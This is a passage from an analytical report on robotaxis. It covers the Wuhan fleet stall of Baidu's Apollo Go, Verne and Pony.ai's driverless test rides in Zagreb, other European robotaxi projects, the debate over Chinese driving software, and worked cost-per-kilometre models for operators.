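Baidu began carrying paying passengers in Wuhan with nobody in the driver's seat in August 2022, nearly four years before MOIA opened its supervised pilot in Hamburg. Its service, Apollo Go, became a standard example of how far Europe had fallen behind. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of its cars stopped in Wuhan's traffic, some with passengers inside, and the next day Baidu stopped taking bookings in the city. Lahiri described Wuhan on 24 July as having an extensive fleet that ran around the clock, but the cars had only just begun to reappear, some with safety drivers.

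### How the service grew

Wuhan let Apollo Go expand in steps. The cars began crossing the Yangtze, which divides the city, in February 2024, according to dated headlines in DoNews' *萝卜快跑* (Apollo Go's Chinese name). The operating area eventually reached 3,000 square kilometres, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). That is nearly twice the size of Greater London but about a third of the Wuhan municipality, which includes a lot of countryside.

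The size of the Wuhan fleet is uncertain, but several hundred cars is the safer estimate. An AI-generated summary beside Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) puts the fleet at more than 1,000 cars as of late 2024, while Bloomberg reported hundreds in 2026.

A 10-kilometre driverless trip cost 4 to 16 yuan (about $0.60 to $2.35), compared with 18 to 30 yuan in an ordinary taxi, according to 王 (2026), in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*. At its busiest, a car made about 20 trips a day. Even if every trip were 10 kilometres at the top fare, the car would take in only 320 yuan ($47) a day.

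Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, nevertheless said in August 2025 that Apollo Go was breaking even per car in Wuhan. *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, points out that this means a car's fares covered its direct running costs, not that the whole business made money.

Baidu publishes totals for all its cities together, so the figures below include much more than Wuhan.

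| Reported | Cities | Rides since launch | Self-driving distance | Of which driverless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 22 | Over 17 million | Over 240 million km | Over 140 million km |
| April–May 2026 | 27 | Over 22 million | Over 330 million km | Over 220 million km |
| August 2026 | 28 | Not given | Over 350 million km | Over 240 million km |
| October 2026 | 30 | Not given | Over 390 million km | Not given |

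Apollo Go's fleet added about 13 million kilometres a month between October 2025 and May 2026, then only about 7 million a month until August, which reflects the loss of Wuhan. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* gives the October totals, and 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, gives the latest.

China was far ahead of Europe in 2026, but its largest robotaxi service, Apollo Go, was smaller than Waymo even before the stall. According to MarketBeat (2026), Apollo Go gave 3.2 million driverless rides in the first quarter of 2026, or about 246,000 a week, when Waymo was already giving more than 400,000 a week. In the third quarter Apollo Go covered about 34 million kilometres, or 1.6 million miles a week. Waymo had passed four million miles a week by June.

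### The evening of 31 March

Wuhan police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. on a Tuesday. Calls then came in "one after another" about driverless taxis that had stopped in the middle of the road, according to the police statement in The Star's *Wuhan police* (2026). In a video published by the Shanghai news outlet The Paper, a traffic police officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, GDN Online reported. Some were on the city's ring roads, where other drivers hit them from behind. Police said nobody was injured.

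One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. Lu said in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that a 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Customer service didn't answer repeated calls, and the app still showed the trip as under way. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car blamed a "network issue". Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was rushing past.

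Other passengers had mixed success getting help. One passenger's screen said staff would arrive within five minutes. Nobody had come after ten, so the passenger pressed the SOS button, reached customer service in seconds and got out. Another pressed the button several times, was cut off each time, and had to call customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

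Police said they suspected a system failure had caused the stall, and Wuhan's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish the results of an investigation. Almost four months later, neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause, according to *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (Bloomberg, in The Star, 2026).

The cars most likely stopped because they lost contact with Baidu's servers. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a broken link was more likely than a fault in the driving software because so many cars stopped together. The recorded message and Lu's account also support this explanation. In Lu's account, the car pulled off the main carriageway once the SOS system responded, so its motor and steering still worked. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, from the online column 凤凰网科技, states as fact that losing the link triggered a programmed safety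 stop, but gives no official source.

### Why so many cars stopped together

Ordinary breakdowns happen one at a time. Suppose 500 robotaxis are on the road and each breaks down once in 1,000 hours. The fleet then has

500 / 1,000 = 0.5 breakdowns an hour,

and the chance of 100 in the same hour is practically zero. But if all 500 cars need the same server, one fault there can stop every one of them. Engineers could make each car ten times as reliable, and a server fault would still stop 500.

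The cars in a fleet share mobile networks, maps and usually a software version, as well as a server. In August 2024 a map fault forced Apollo Go to suspend service, according to FintecDaily. The shared weak point can also lie outside the company. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped, though nothing in the cars had broken.

The fault in Wuhan may have reached only part of the fleet, since the count of about 100 cars is well below most estimates of the fleet's size. Other cars may simply have been parked or charging.

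The safety stop probably made things worse. A car that loses contact with its control room has a good reason to stop, because nobody can help if something else goes wrong. Stopping is harmless on a quiet street, but a stationary car in a live lane of an elevated ring road at night is a hazard, and a hundred of them can block the staff trying to reach them. Zhu said the cars should have been able to pull over, which they can do only if the cars, rather than the servers, decide where to stop.

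### How many people does remote help need?

Robotaxi companies employ remote workers who help when the software cannot reliably determine what the car should do, for example when someone waves a Waymo through a red light. One person can look after many cars because most trips need no help. Baidu does not appear to have published a current ratio of cars to remote workers for Wuhan, but Waymo's figures from California roughly indicate the workload.

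If 500 cars each made 20 trips a day and needed help as often as Waymo's, about four times per 100 rides, they would send

500 × 20 × 0.04 = 400 requests a day,

or about 17 an hour. At five minutes each, that would keep fewer than two people busy on average. A control room with ten workers on shift would look generous, at one for every 50 cars.

But if 100 cars asked for help at once and each took ten minutes, the same ten workers would need 100 minutes to help them all, which is close to the time Lu spent on the ring road. A company that staffs for a normal day will be short of people in this kind of emergency. And if the link has failed, remote workers may not be able to move the car, so someone has to drive out to it.

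China's regulators addressed this in a mandatory national standard, which its drafters finished on 16 June and submitted for approval. 王 reports that the standard allows remote assistance but forbids the driving system from depending on it. If the connection fails, the car must cope using its own computers, for example by making a safe stop. SAE's definition of Level 4 includes the same condition. Whether the standard would have helped on 31 March depends on how strictly inspectors interpret "safe", because a car that halts in its lane has also stopped without remote help.

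### The licence pause and the slow return

In April, three national agencies called in officials from the cities with robotaxis and told them to review safety. Regulators also stopped issuing new Level 4 permits, according to a Bloomberg report in The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new tests or enter new cities. Services that already had permits could continue, and Baidu's competitors Pony.ai and WeRide said theirs were running normally.

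The review ended in late June, and some cities had begun issuing permits again by 24 July. Momenta received one of the first, for trials in Shenzhen. The industry therefore lost about three months of expansion, and Baidu lost more. Its cars were missing from several other cities during the spring, and in late June the Apollo Go app still listed Wuhan as open but showed no cars available.

From early August, people could book rides again in Wuhan's Economic Development Zone, Caidian and Hanyang districts, all away from the busiest part of the centre. Riders in the zone completed trips, while some in Caidian waited a long time without getting a car. In mid-November, eight months after the stall, the old service had not fully returned. Local officials still described the activity in the zone as road testing to prepare for a phased return of the commercial pilot, according to 虎嗅网.

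Baidu left Wuhan out of the robotaxi news in its third-quarter results and emphasised Shenzhen, where driverless orders rose by about 170% from the previous quarter. The rise is hard to interpret because Apollo Go had resumed normal service in Shenzhen only around June, so part of it may be recovery, and Baidu didn't disclose how many cars it had there.

Two days after those results, Li said Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times as good as that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record* (2026). Baidu doesn't appear to have published crash lists and benchmarks like those that let outsiders check Waymo's claims. Even an accurate count of injuries would leave out the service's worst evening, because nobody was hurt.

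### Which explanations for China's lead hold up?

Lahiri lists several reasons why China got ahead of Europe, mostly without data. The services run mainly in designated areas rather than whole cities, which the article mentions but doesn't count among the reasons. It may well be one, because Chinese cities allow robotaxis in small areas first and then widen them. Wuhan did this for years before the stall and started again from the outer districts afterwards. Baidu got permission for paid driverless rides in one district of Shenzhen in June 2023, and the city has since amended its rules to explore opening all its streets. European companies also start small, but Wuhan kept enlarging the area while Baidu was running without drivers, so the company could learn from a real service.

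There is also good evidence that the vehicles are cheap. In 2024, Baidu put the price of its sixth-generation robotaxi at 204,600 yuan, 60% less than the previous model. That is about $30,000 for the complete car. Outside estimates put the cost of just the sensors and computers on one of Waymo's Jaguars at roughly the same amount.

State support for robotaxis is real but less dependable than it sounds. Officials can open a whole city to robotaxis, but they can also stop companies from expanding by freezing new permits, as they did twice in under two years. The first freeze followed protests in Wuhan in 2024 by residents who feared that taxi drivers would lose their jobs. Bloomberg reported that regulators stopped approving new permits late that year to calm the public, then resumed in early 2025. Officials do not appear to have answered the drivers directly. Baidu was blunter when a complaint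 in May 2024 accused its cars of seriously disrupting traffic. It called the complaint badly at odds with the facts and went to the police.

China has plenty of competition. Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide each have more than 1,000 robotaxis, according to FintecDaily. The carmaker XPeng announced a robotaxi project in November 2025 and gave its first internal test ride eight months later, while Baidu was absent from Wuhan, according to 新浪网's *萝卜快跑“趴窝”三个月后，小鹏、吉利为何加速入场？* (2026). Rivalry plausibly speeds up development, but these examples don't show by how much. London also had several contenders in 2026 but no driverless rides.

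Public acceptance is the weakest of the explanations. Lahiri says Chinese consumers are more willing to trust driverless cars, but cites no survey. Millions of rides show that people use the service, though at those prices they might use it without trusting it much. 王 found riders who missed having clean cars and no driver who might refuse a trip or demand extra money. One passenger was less keen after being stuck on an elevated road and receiving only a half-price voucher. Some human drivers were glad to see the cars go, and one called them by a Wuhan word for a simpleton. Social media is a poor guide to public acceptance because investigators found paid accounts behind some of the attacks on Baidu after the stall.

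### What could Europe copy?

Wuhan's stepwise expansion is what European cities could copy most easily. Under German law a company can already ask for a larger operating area, and a British permit can start with a few streets. The cities would need to accept that each step carries some risk, and be as ready as Wuhan was to move the taxis back to the outskirts when something fails.

The economics of Wuhan's robotaxis would be very different in Europe. A 10-kilometre taxi ride in Wuhan costs $4, so removing the driver saves little, and Baidu still had to charge less than that. The same ride costs several times as much in London, where removing the driver would save far more. Li has similarly said that markets abroad could offer better prices. But the people who clean the cars, fetch them and answer the SOS calls would also cost more.

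The driving itself would transfer less well. Many of the cars that stalled in Wuhan were on wide ring roads, where traffic could get past. On a London street with parked cars on both sides, one stationary robotaxi could hold up a bus and an ambulance behind it. Recordings from Wuhan would also be of limited use for training, because the streets differ and Chinese law restricts sending such data abroad. In Europe, the cameras would record faces and number plates, which count as personal data under EU law, so a company would have to justify what it keeps and where it sends it.

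On liability, China is moving towards the European position. A draft traffic law that legislators first considered on 25 August would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for offences committed while the car drives itself, unless the company can prove that the system wasn't to blame. But a week earlier, Baidu updated the risk notice in its app. The notice lists network faults, power failures and hacking as known risks, which customers accept by ordering a ride. British consumer law would not let a company use such a notice to avoid liability for injuring someone through negligence.

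European authorities could also learn from how the fleet failed. Testing one car at a time won't show what happens when a hundred lose their connection in the same minute. Before allowing a large driverless service, an authority could ask the company to disconnect its whole test fleet and record where every car stops and how long staff take to reach it. An outage in Wayve's present London service wouldn't provide this evidence, because the licensed drivers would take the wheel and carry on.

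## How did Zagreb get driverless rides first, and who else is in Europe?

On 10 September 2026, Verne and Pony.ai began carrying passengers around Zagreb with nobody in the driver's seat, which they called a first for Europe. Pony.ai already ran driverless taxis in China, and Croatia let the companies carry passengers without a safety operator while the car was still a test vehicle. Only invited people can take these rides, and paying robotaxi customers in Zagreb still ride with a safety operator.

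### From paid rides to an empty driver's seat

Verne is a spin-off from the Rimac Group, a Croatian maker of very fast electric cars, according to The Next Web (2026). It has worked on robotaxis since 2019 and has presented its own two-seater, which has no steering wheel or pedals. But the cars now in service are Arcfox Alpha T5s, ordinary-looking electric SUVs from the Chinese carmaker BAIC, with Pony.ai's seventh-generation driving system. Verne runs the service, and Uber brings in some customers.

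The three companies announced their partnership on 26 March. Validation on public roads was already under way, according to *Verne, Pony.ai, and Uber Partner to Launch Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service* (2026), so they could open just 13 days later, on 8 April. Anyone could then book and pay for a supervised ride in Verne's app. The cars ran from 7 a.m. to 9 p.m. in an area of about 90 square kilometres that included the airport, according to *Pony.ai Advances Global Deployment with Launch of Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service* (2026). *First driverless robotaxi in Europe* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that the service started with nine cars and a promotional fare of €1.99.

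*Uber launches its first European robotaxi rides in Zagreb* (Popa, 2026) reported that Uber's customers could request the same cars from August, still with a safety operator on board. The driverless rides followed three weeks later, on a 22-kilometre route that links Verne's headquarters and a business district with the airport. Verne's staff watch the cars remotely. The company has replaced the front passenger seat with a large screen and storage.

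A reporter from the Croatian news agency Hina tried the route in October. *Volan ostaje, vozača nema* (Mrazović, 2026) reports that the car obeyed the signs, coped with junctions and never braked suddenly. Verne arranged the trip as a demonstration, so it is about as informative as the short drives Wayve has offered journalists. The system currently limits the car to 80 km/h and won't let it set off until the doors are closed and the seat belt is fastened.

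Filip Cindrić, Verne's director of operations, told Mrazović that the company prepared its system by mapping Zagreb and collecting data there. The map includes every sign, pedestrian crossing, cycle lane and tram track. Verne's service is therefore better evidence for Waymo's approach of mapping a city first than for Wayve's approach, though one small service can't show that the map was necessary.

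### Test rides or a driverless service?

Press accounts differ on who could take the driverless rides in September. Popa reported on 11 September that passengers booked them through the Uber app. A day earlier, Poslovni dnevnik's *Verne i Pony.ai započeli potpuno autonomne testne vožnje u Zagrebu* (2026) had reported that the rides were not yet commercial and would not be available in the Uber or Verne app for now.

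The Croatian business paper is almost certainly right. *Pony.ai and Verne Kick Off Fully Driverless Robotaxi Test Rides in Zagreb* (Pony.ai, 2026) matches its account, describing test rides for invited passengers. The other version most likely combined two kinds of ride in the same city, since Uber customers could book a car with an operator and Verne's guests could ride in one without. The driverless rides aren't commercial, so the guests presumably pay nothing.

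In mid-October, Verne was testing its driverless rides and planned to extend them to more than 100 kilometres of routes across the city, at first only for its employees. It wants to open the service to the public in 2027 with 30 vehicles. Verne was still testing on 3 December, and it does not appear to have said how many of its cars run without an operator.

The paid service is small too. Verne counted more than 5,000 rides between 8 April and 13 October, a period of 188 days. That comes to

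5,000 / 188 ≈ 27 rides a day,

or about three for each of the nine original cars. A busy Apollo Go car in Wuhan made about 20.

By 10 September, the fleet had also driven more than 200,000 kilometres. Even if it had already completed all 5,000 rides by then, that would be 40 kilometres per ride, nearly twice the length of the airport route. Customers can't have been on board for most of that distance, which the cars probably drove for tests, data collection and trips to pick-up points.

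Passengers gave the rides an average of 4.7 out of 5, but they can't judge the risk of a rare crash. Nor can anyone else from this much driving. The 200,000 kilometres are about 124,000 miles, so by the method used for Wayve's London fleet, a spotless record would put the upper bound at

3.0 / 0.124 ≈ 24 serious crashes per million miles,

and that would still be with an operator ready to intervene. The more useful evidence comes from China, where Pony.ai runs driverless commercial services in four large cities. It reports more than 40 million driverless kilometres, or about 25 million miles. That is far more than any other developer with passengers in Europe has driven without an operator, but only about a twelfth of Waymo's American total.

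### How did Croatia clear the rides?

In 2024, Croatian traffic law already exempted fully automated vehicles from the rule that drivers must sit in the driver's seat, according to a government bill submitted to the Sabor, Croatia's parliament (2024). But the law lacked conditions for developing such vehicles and using them in traffic, an Interior Ministry official said in Hina's *Croatia prepares legal framework for approval of driverless and automated vehicles* (2024). The bill added definitions and conditions and adapted the law to the EU's vehicle safety rules.

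Parliament amended two laws late that year. According to Total Croatia News' *Interior Ministry Prepares for Rimac Autonomous Vehicles*, the Interior Ministry's proposals also covered tests in real traffic, and the government wanted to pass the proposals by an urgent procedure so that Rimac's taxis could use the roads. Rimac, a Croatian company, had thus given the government a reason to act early, though the first cars to benefit came from China.

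The ministry's draft technical rules, *Pravilnik o izmjenama i dopunama Pravilnika o tehničkim uvjetima vozila*, are published on e-Savjetovanja, the government's consultation site. They require a fully automated vehicle to choose its lane, direction and speed so that it drives safely within a defined area, which is in effect an operating area.

Alvarez reports that Verne and Pony.ai's driverless rides take place under Croatia's rules for testing prototypes on public roads, and Pony.ai refers to approvals for tests with passengers. So the companies did not need permission for a finished driverless service in September. Croatia let them carry passengers without an operator during testing, which German and British rules don't allow.

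Starting with a few cars on one route is reasonable, because a regulator can watch the system at work before deciding on a larger service. It also means the first passengers ride before anyone has certified the finished product. The companies do not appear to have published the safety evidence behind their approvals, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the Croatian authorities were.

The permission comes from Croatian law, so it covers only Croatian roads. Unlike EU type approval, a prototype test permit doesn't carry over to other member states, so one of Verne's cars would need a new permit to drive without a driver in neighboring Slovenia. Verne is already testing in some other European cities and will have to satisfy the authorities in each country. Pony.ai's plan with Uber for more than 2,000 cars in Europe depends far more on those approvals than on Croatia's.

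### What does the city still have to decide?

Zagreb has to change its traffic rules before Verne can sell driverless rides. According to Večernji.hr's *Stižu nova pravila za robotaksije u Zagrebu!*, Croatia's road transport law requires a local authority to approve transport services in its area, and the authority must first decide how driverless vehicles may use its streets.

The city's proposal became public on 3 December. Antunović (2026), in *Tomašević priprema grad za Rimčeve robotaksije, otvara im gotovo sve ulice!*, reported that the city wants to let the cars drive wherever other motor vehicles may. tportal's *Zagreb mijenja pravila za Rimčeve robotaksije* (2026) reported that the proposal would apply to every operator and sets no limit on the number of cars and no starting date for commercial driverless rides. The change is only one of the conditions for commercial rides, so paid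 driverless rides would not start as soon as it is adopted.

London's mayor wants the power to cap robotaxis, while Zagreb has a chance to write its own rules and proposes hardly any restrictions. With 30 cars planned, a cap there would make little difference in 2027, but it could matter if Verne succeeds and others follow. The city may still be able to track the number of robotaxis, because the Sabor, Croatia's parliament, has amended the taxi law so that local authorities issue a permit for each taxi and publish the figures.

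Zagreb's proposed street rule is permissive, so it would also let Verne decide how quickly to expand, within whatever the national authorities allow. Wuhan opened its streets to Apollo Go in stages. Verne says it will expand in a similar way, but the rule wouldn't require it to.

Verne's own two-seater will take longer. The current car must still have a steering wheel and pedals, and Cindrić said the legal basis for a car without them doesn't yet exist. Verne has drawn €89.7 million of public money from Croatia's recovery plan to develop the two-seater. A state agency is assessing whether the company met its targets, and chief executive Marko Pejković said Verne would repay the whole sum if necessary.

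Public money helped to develop a car that isn't on the road. Pejković told Mrazović that the service now operating is a separate project, which has attracted more than €150 million in private investment. Verne plans to raise significantly more to enter other cities, and existing investors including Uber, Kia and a Saudi investment fund are ready to contribute again.

### Who else is in Europe?

Besides Zagreb, only London (Wayve and Uber) and Hamburg (MOIA) were known to have robotaxis carrying members of the public by early December. The London and Hamburg services still had safety operators. Most other projects were still being planned or tested.

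| Driving software | Partner | City | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai | Verne, Uber | Zagreb | Paid supervised rides; driverless test rides for invited passengers |
| Baidu | Lyft | London | Plan for tests and a service in 2026; no public rides reported |
| Momenta | Uber | Munich | Plan for Level 4 tests in 2026 |
| Autobrains | Uber | Munich | Plan from June 2026 |
| WeRide | Uber | Madrid | Plan for a test |
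| Pony.ai | Stellantis | Luxembourg | Plan for road tests |

Baidu and Lyft wanted to bring robotaxis to Britain and Germany in 2026, according to heise's *First in Munich* (2025). They could not have opened a driverless service in London by 21 October, because the government had not put any company's car on its list. A supervised service would need private hire licences like Wayve's, and Baidu and Lyft do not appear to have obtained any. Baidu also spent those months trying to restore its service in Wuhan, which is unlikely to have helped its case in London.

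In Munich, Uber has two possible suppliers of driving software. It named Momenta in September 2025, for Level 4 tests in 2026, and added Autobrains in June 2026. It is unclear whose software will drive Uber's first passengers there. Waymo plans to open in the city in late 2027, so Uber has about a year to get ahead.

Momenta, a competitor of Wayve, has the same strategy and is further along. It sells driver assistance to carmakers and uses the experience to develop robotaxis. Momenta had put its system in 400,000 customers' cars when Wayve had none (Momenta, 2025). BMW and Mercedes-Benz use it in cars for the Chinese market.

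In Madrid, Uber and WeRide have announced a test and Waymo is preparing a service, but it is unclear whether either project has carried passengers. Euronews' *From Madrid to Zagreb, Europe's autonomous vehicles are multiplying* (2026) described a wave of approvals across the EU and regulators moving faster than expected. Its examples included Tesla's driver assistance, which needs an attentive driver, and driverless lorries that connect Lidl warehouses. Those approvals may show that regulators are becoming more open to automation, but they don't increase the number of robotaxis.

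### Should Europe use Chinese driving software?

Chinese companies supply the software for most of these projects, and Pony.ai may also supply the vans that Stellantis and Bolt want to run around Paris. European cities therefore have to decide whether they are comfortable with Chinese software controlling cars on their streets.

The best argument for using non-European software is speed. Verne went from its first paid ride to its first driverless one in five months because Pony.ai had already developed and used a driverless system elsewhere. Wayve tested in London for seven years before it offered supervised rides to the public. A European city that insisted on European software would probably wait longer for driverless taxis and learn less in the meantime about how they affect its traffic.

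Price is a weaker argument, at least on the evidence from Zagreb. Chinese robotaxis can be cheap (Baidu's costs $30,000), but Verne does not appear to have published what it pays for an Arcfox or for Pony.ai's system. The €1.99 fare was a promotion, so it doesn't indicate the cost of a ride.

The data problem arises because a robotaxi films everything around it, including people who never agreed to be filmed, and over a few months a fleet can build a detailed record of a city. Total Croatia News reported that Rimac's planned vehicles would store camera footage only when a crash or similar event triggered a recording device. If Verne followed that rule strictly in the present cars, Pony.ai would get few ordinary street scenes to learn from. The companies do not appear to have said what footage they keep, or whether any of it leaves Europe.

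EU privacy law covers faces and number plates, but it gives less protection to recordings of a bridge or a barracks entrance, which may be sensitive even if they contain no personal data.

The security worry is that whoever can update a fleet's software can change how every car in it behaves. In the Wuhan stall, a hundred cars stopped together by accident, and a government could order a company under its authority to cause something similar on purpose. A deliberate stall is far less likely than an ordinary server fault, but the consequences could be worse in a crisis, when ambulances most need clear roads. Verne's control room in Zagreb offers some protection only if its staff can operate the fleet without Pony.ai's help.

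The Zagreb service also depends on foreign industry. The car and driving software are Chinese, the main computer uses American chips from Nvidia, and the booking platform with the most customers is American. Verne handles operations and the passenger's experience. Cindrić is content with that division. He expects driving systems to become more or less the same, so Verne won't develop its own and will concentrate on things like films for passengers.

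If he is right, Verne could switch suppliers whenever it liked, and dependence on Pony.ai would be a small problem. Interchangeable systems would be a much bigger problem for Wayve, which has only driving software to sell. But the systems are not interchangeable yet. A new one would need its own tests and approvals, even in the same car, and a city with hundreds of Pony.ai taxis would have trouble replacing them quickly if relations with China broke down.

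Neither the EU nor Britain appears to have a rule in force that excludes a driving system because it is Chinese. In the United States, a Commerce Department rule from January 2025 bars the sale of connected cars with Chinese driving software, starting with the 2027 model year.

Europe would lose a lot by copying that ban now, since it would remove the only system known to be carrying robotaxi passengers in the EU without an operator. Authorities could reduce most of the risk by requiring companies to store recordings in Europe, have each software update checked before it reaches the cars, and show that a local team can bring the fleet to a safe stop without the supplier. Those conditions would make sense for Waymo as well. They would not remove the industrial dependence, which Europe can reduce only by having a working system of its own.

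Stellantis can use Pony.ai in Luxembourg and perhaps Paris, but the American rule already means it needs another supplier for any robotaxi it wants to sell in the United States.

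## Which business model could make robotaxi rides pay in Europe?

A robotaxi costs its operator $5 to $10 per kilometre, according to *Here at Last*, an analysis from the consultancy BCG by Hagenmaier, Pfaffinger and colleagues (2026). They expect the cost to fall to about 80 cents in the United States by 2035, with European costs slightly higher at first. Nearly every robotaxi in Europe still carries a safety operator, and removing that person would save the most. After that, the cost per kilometre depends mainly on how many paying passengers each car carries in a day. Waymo tries to fill its cars mostly through its own app, while Wayve and Stellantis would rely on Uber.

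### Who pays and who carries the risk?

According to Nachez (2026) in *Robotaxi in London*, Waymo combines the fleet, the software and the app, and hires companies such as Moove to look after the cars. It keeps what is left of the fare after paying them, but bears the loss when a car stands idle or wears out sooner than planned. Waymo doesn't follow this model everywhere. In Austin, customers book its cars through Uber, although Nachez gives the city as an example of Waymo selling rides without an intermediary.

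Under the plan that Stellantis, Wayve and Uber have agreed to explore, Stellantis would earn money by selling vehicles, Wayve by licensing software and Uber by taking a share of the fare. Stellantis would carry the least risk, because the buyer bears the cost of idle robotaxis. In London the buyer is Uber. Fortune (2026) pointed out in March that owning robotaxis exposes Uber to depreciation, idle time and the consequences of any incident, after the company spent years insisting that it was only a marketplace.

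In Uber's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi said the company would spend its own money on robotaxi fleets early on, but expected investors to own them eventually, much as property trusts own hotels. Those investors would bear the cost of idle cars, so they would presumably want a guaranteed rent or a higher return.

Liability is simpler when one company builds the car, writes the software and runs the service. Suppose a robotaxi hits a cyclist because dirt covered a camera. Stellantis might argue that the camera worked, Wayve that Uber should have cleaned it, and Uber that the software should have stopped the car. In Britain the insurer would pay the cyclist first, and the companies would then argue about who reimburses the insurer. The three companies do not appear to have said how they would divide such claims.

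Uber would also keep the customer. It would know who rides, where and when, and could switch to another company's cars without its customers having to change apps. In Uber's *Q4 2025 Prepared Remarks* (2026), Khosrowshahi predicted that driving technology would become a commodity and that the platform with the busiest cars would capture "a large share of value". That would be bad for Wayve, which has only the technology to sell.

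### What does a paid kilometre cost?

The basic formula is

cost per paid kilometre = (vehicle + labour + energy + depot + insurance cost per day) / paid kilometres per day.

Companies publish few of these costs, so an example for a European city needs several assumptions. This one assumes that a car makes 20 trips a day, as a busy Apollo Go car did in Wuhan. Each trip is 6 kilometres, the distance used for German taxi prices in PwC's *The Evolution of Shared Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a study with the University of St. Gallen. The car therefore drives 120 paid kilometres a day. Waymo's cars in California drove almost half their miles without a passenger in the third quarter, so the example adds 120 empty kilometres.

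The example's car price is based on Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), in which Khosrowshahi said the Lucid robotaxis Uber has ordered could cost $70,000 to $80,000 each. The four-year life and the costs of maintenance, cleaning and insurance are American estimates from the blog Live in the Future, a weak source. The example treats a dollar as a euro, which slightly overstates these costs. The figures for the wage, staffing, electricity and parking are assumptions.

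| Cost per car per day | Basis | Safety operator | Remote worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | €80,000 over four years, plus €4,000 a year for maintenance | €66 | €66 |
| Labour | €25 an hour for 16 hours; one remote worker for ten cars | €400 | €40 |
| Energy | 240 km at 0.2 kWh per km and €0.30 per kWh | €14 | €14 |
| Depot | €5,000 a year for cleaning, €4,000 for parking and a charger | €25 | €25 |
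| Insurance | €8,000 a year | €22 | €22 |
| Total | | €527 | €167 |

The cost per paid kilometre is therefore

527 / 120 ≈ €4.39 with a safety operator, and

167 / 120 ≈ €1.39 with one remote worker for ten cars.

A 6-kilometre ride would cost about €26 to provide with the operator and €8 without. Neither figure includes Wayve's licence fee, Uber's commission, tax or the cost of developing the software.

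While the operator is on board, a robotaxi is very unlikely to cost less to run than an ordinary taxi, because it needs the same labour and a more expensive car. Wayve's passengers in London pay ordinary Uber fares, so the companies are almost certainly losing money on these rides and treating the loss as a development cost.

PwC expects a robotaxi in Germany to cost €0.76 to €0.87 per kilometre in 2035, against €1.49 to €2.49 for a taxi with a driver. Spread over all 240 kilometres, including empty ones, the costs in the example are €0.70 per kilometre without the operator and €2.20 with one, close to PwC's figures. Forecasts that count empty kilometres are not directly comparable with those that don't, because counting them halves the cost per kilometre in this example.

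To see which input matters most once the operator has gone, one can halve or double each of them in turn.

| Input (value in the example) | Cost per paid km if halved | Cost per paid km if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Trips per day (20) | €2.66 | €0.75 |
| Price of the car (€80,000) | €1.16 | €1.85 |
| Cars per remote worker (10) | €1.72 | €1.22 |
| Insurance (€8,000 a year) | €1.30 | €1.57 |

The number of trips each car makes per day matters most. Forty is probably out of reach, since Khosrowshahi reported figures from the mid-20s to the low 30s for robotaxis on Uber. Too few trips is a much more likely problem. Verne's nine original cars in Zagreb each averaged about three paid rides a day, and at that rate even the driverless car in the example would cost €8.58 per paid kilometre.

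### Can Uber keep the cars busier?

The best argument for putting robotaxis on Uber is that demand for rides is very uneven. In Austin, Uber's demand on a typical Monday is about 45% of a Saturday's, and in the quietest hours it is about 5% of the week's peak. A company that has only robotaxis must either buy enough for Saturday night and leave most of them idle on Monday, or buy fewer and keep Saturday's customers waiting. Uber can keep a smaller robotaxi fleet busy all week and use human drivers for the peaks. Human drivers can also take over when robotaxis have to stop, as they did in several American cities during winter storms in January.

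Uber estimates that robotaxis on its network in Austin and Atlanta make around 30% more trips a day than robotaxis in other major markets. But Uber also argues in the same document that no two cities are alike, which weakens the comparison.

Even if the 30% is right, the extra trips may not be worth Uber's commission. Suppose passengers pay €2 per kilometre and Uber takes 20%. A driverless car that makes 20 trips a day without Uber brings in €240 and has €73 left after the costs in the table. With Uber it makes 26 trips and brings in €312. Its costs rise to €171 and Uber takes €62, which leaves €79, so the extra trips would just about pay for the commission. At 25%, only €63 would remain, and the car would make more money without Uber unless running and advertising a separate app cost more than the difference.

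In the Stellantis plan, that €79 a day would have to cover Wayve's licence fee, tax and a return for whoever owns the car, whereas Waymo could keep its €73.

A single company can also redesign the car, the software and the app together, and it doesn't pay a supplier's profit margin at every step. PwC found that a single technology company would have the lowest costs in Germany, about 11% to 13% below the two arrangements that involve a taxi operator. PwC still recommends that several companies share the work, because few have all the necessary skills and one company would carry a lot of risk.

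Waymo can bear that risk because Alphabet backs it, but Wayve probably can't. According to Hagenmaier and colleagues, some developers had to invest more than $10 billion before their commercial launch, while Wayve secured $1.5 billion in February, including Uber's conditional funding. Sharing the work is therefore probably the only way for Wayve to get a large fleet on the road.

Either model needs a very large fleet. Hagenmaier and colleagues estimate that an operator breaks even with 15,000 to 20,000 cars, probably spread over 10 to 15 cities. Under the EU's small-series limit, a fleet with only one type of car would take ten years to reach 15,000. The researchers' base forecast is 120,000 robotaxis in Europe by 2035, enough for six to eight operators of that size.

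Opening in a new American city costs $15 million to $30 million, and operators then add only 250 to 300 cars a year. That comes to $50,000 to $100,000 for each of the first 300 cars, roughly the price of the car itself. Software, connectivity, mapping and localisation account for most of the opening cost, so Wayve's ability to drive without city-by-city maps could be worth a lot if it works reliably without a safety operator.

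### What if Uber also sells rides for Wayve's rivals?

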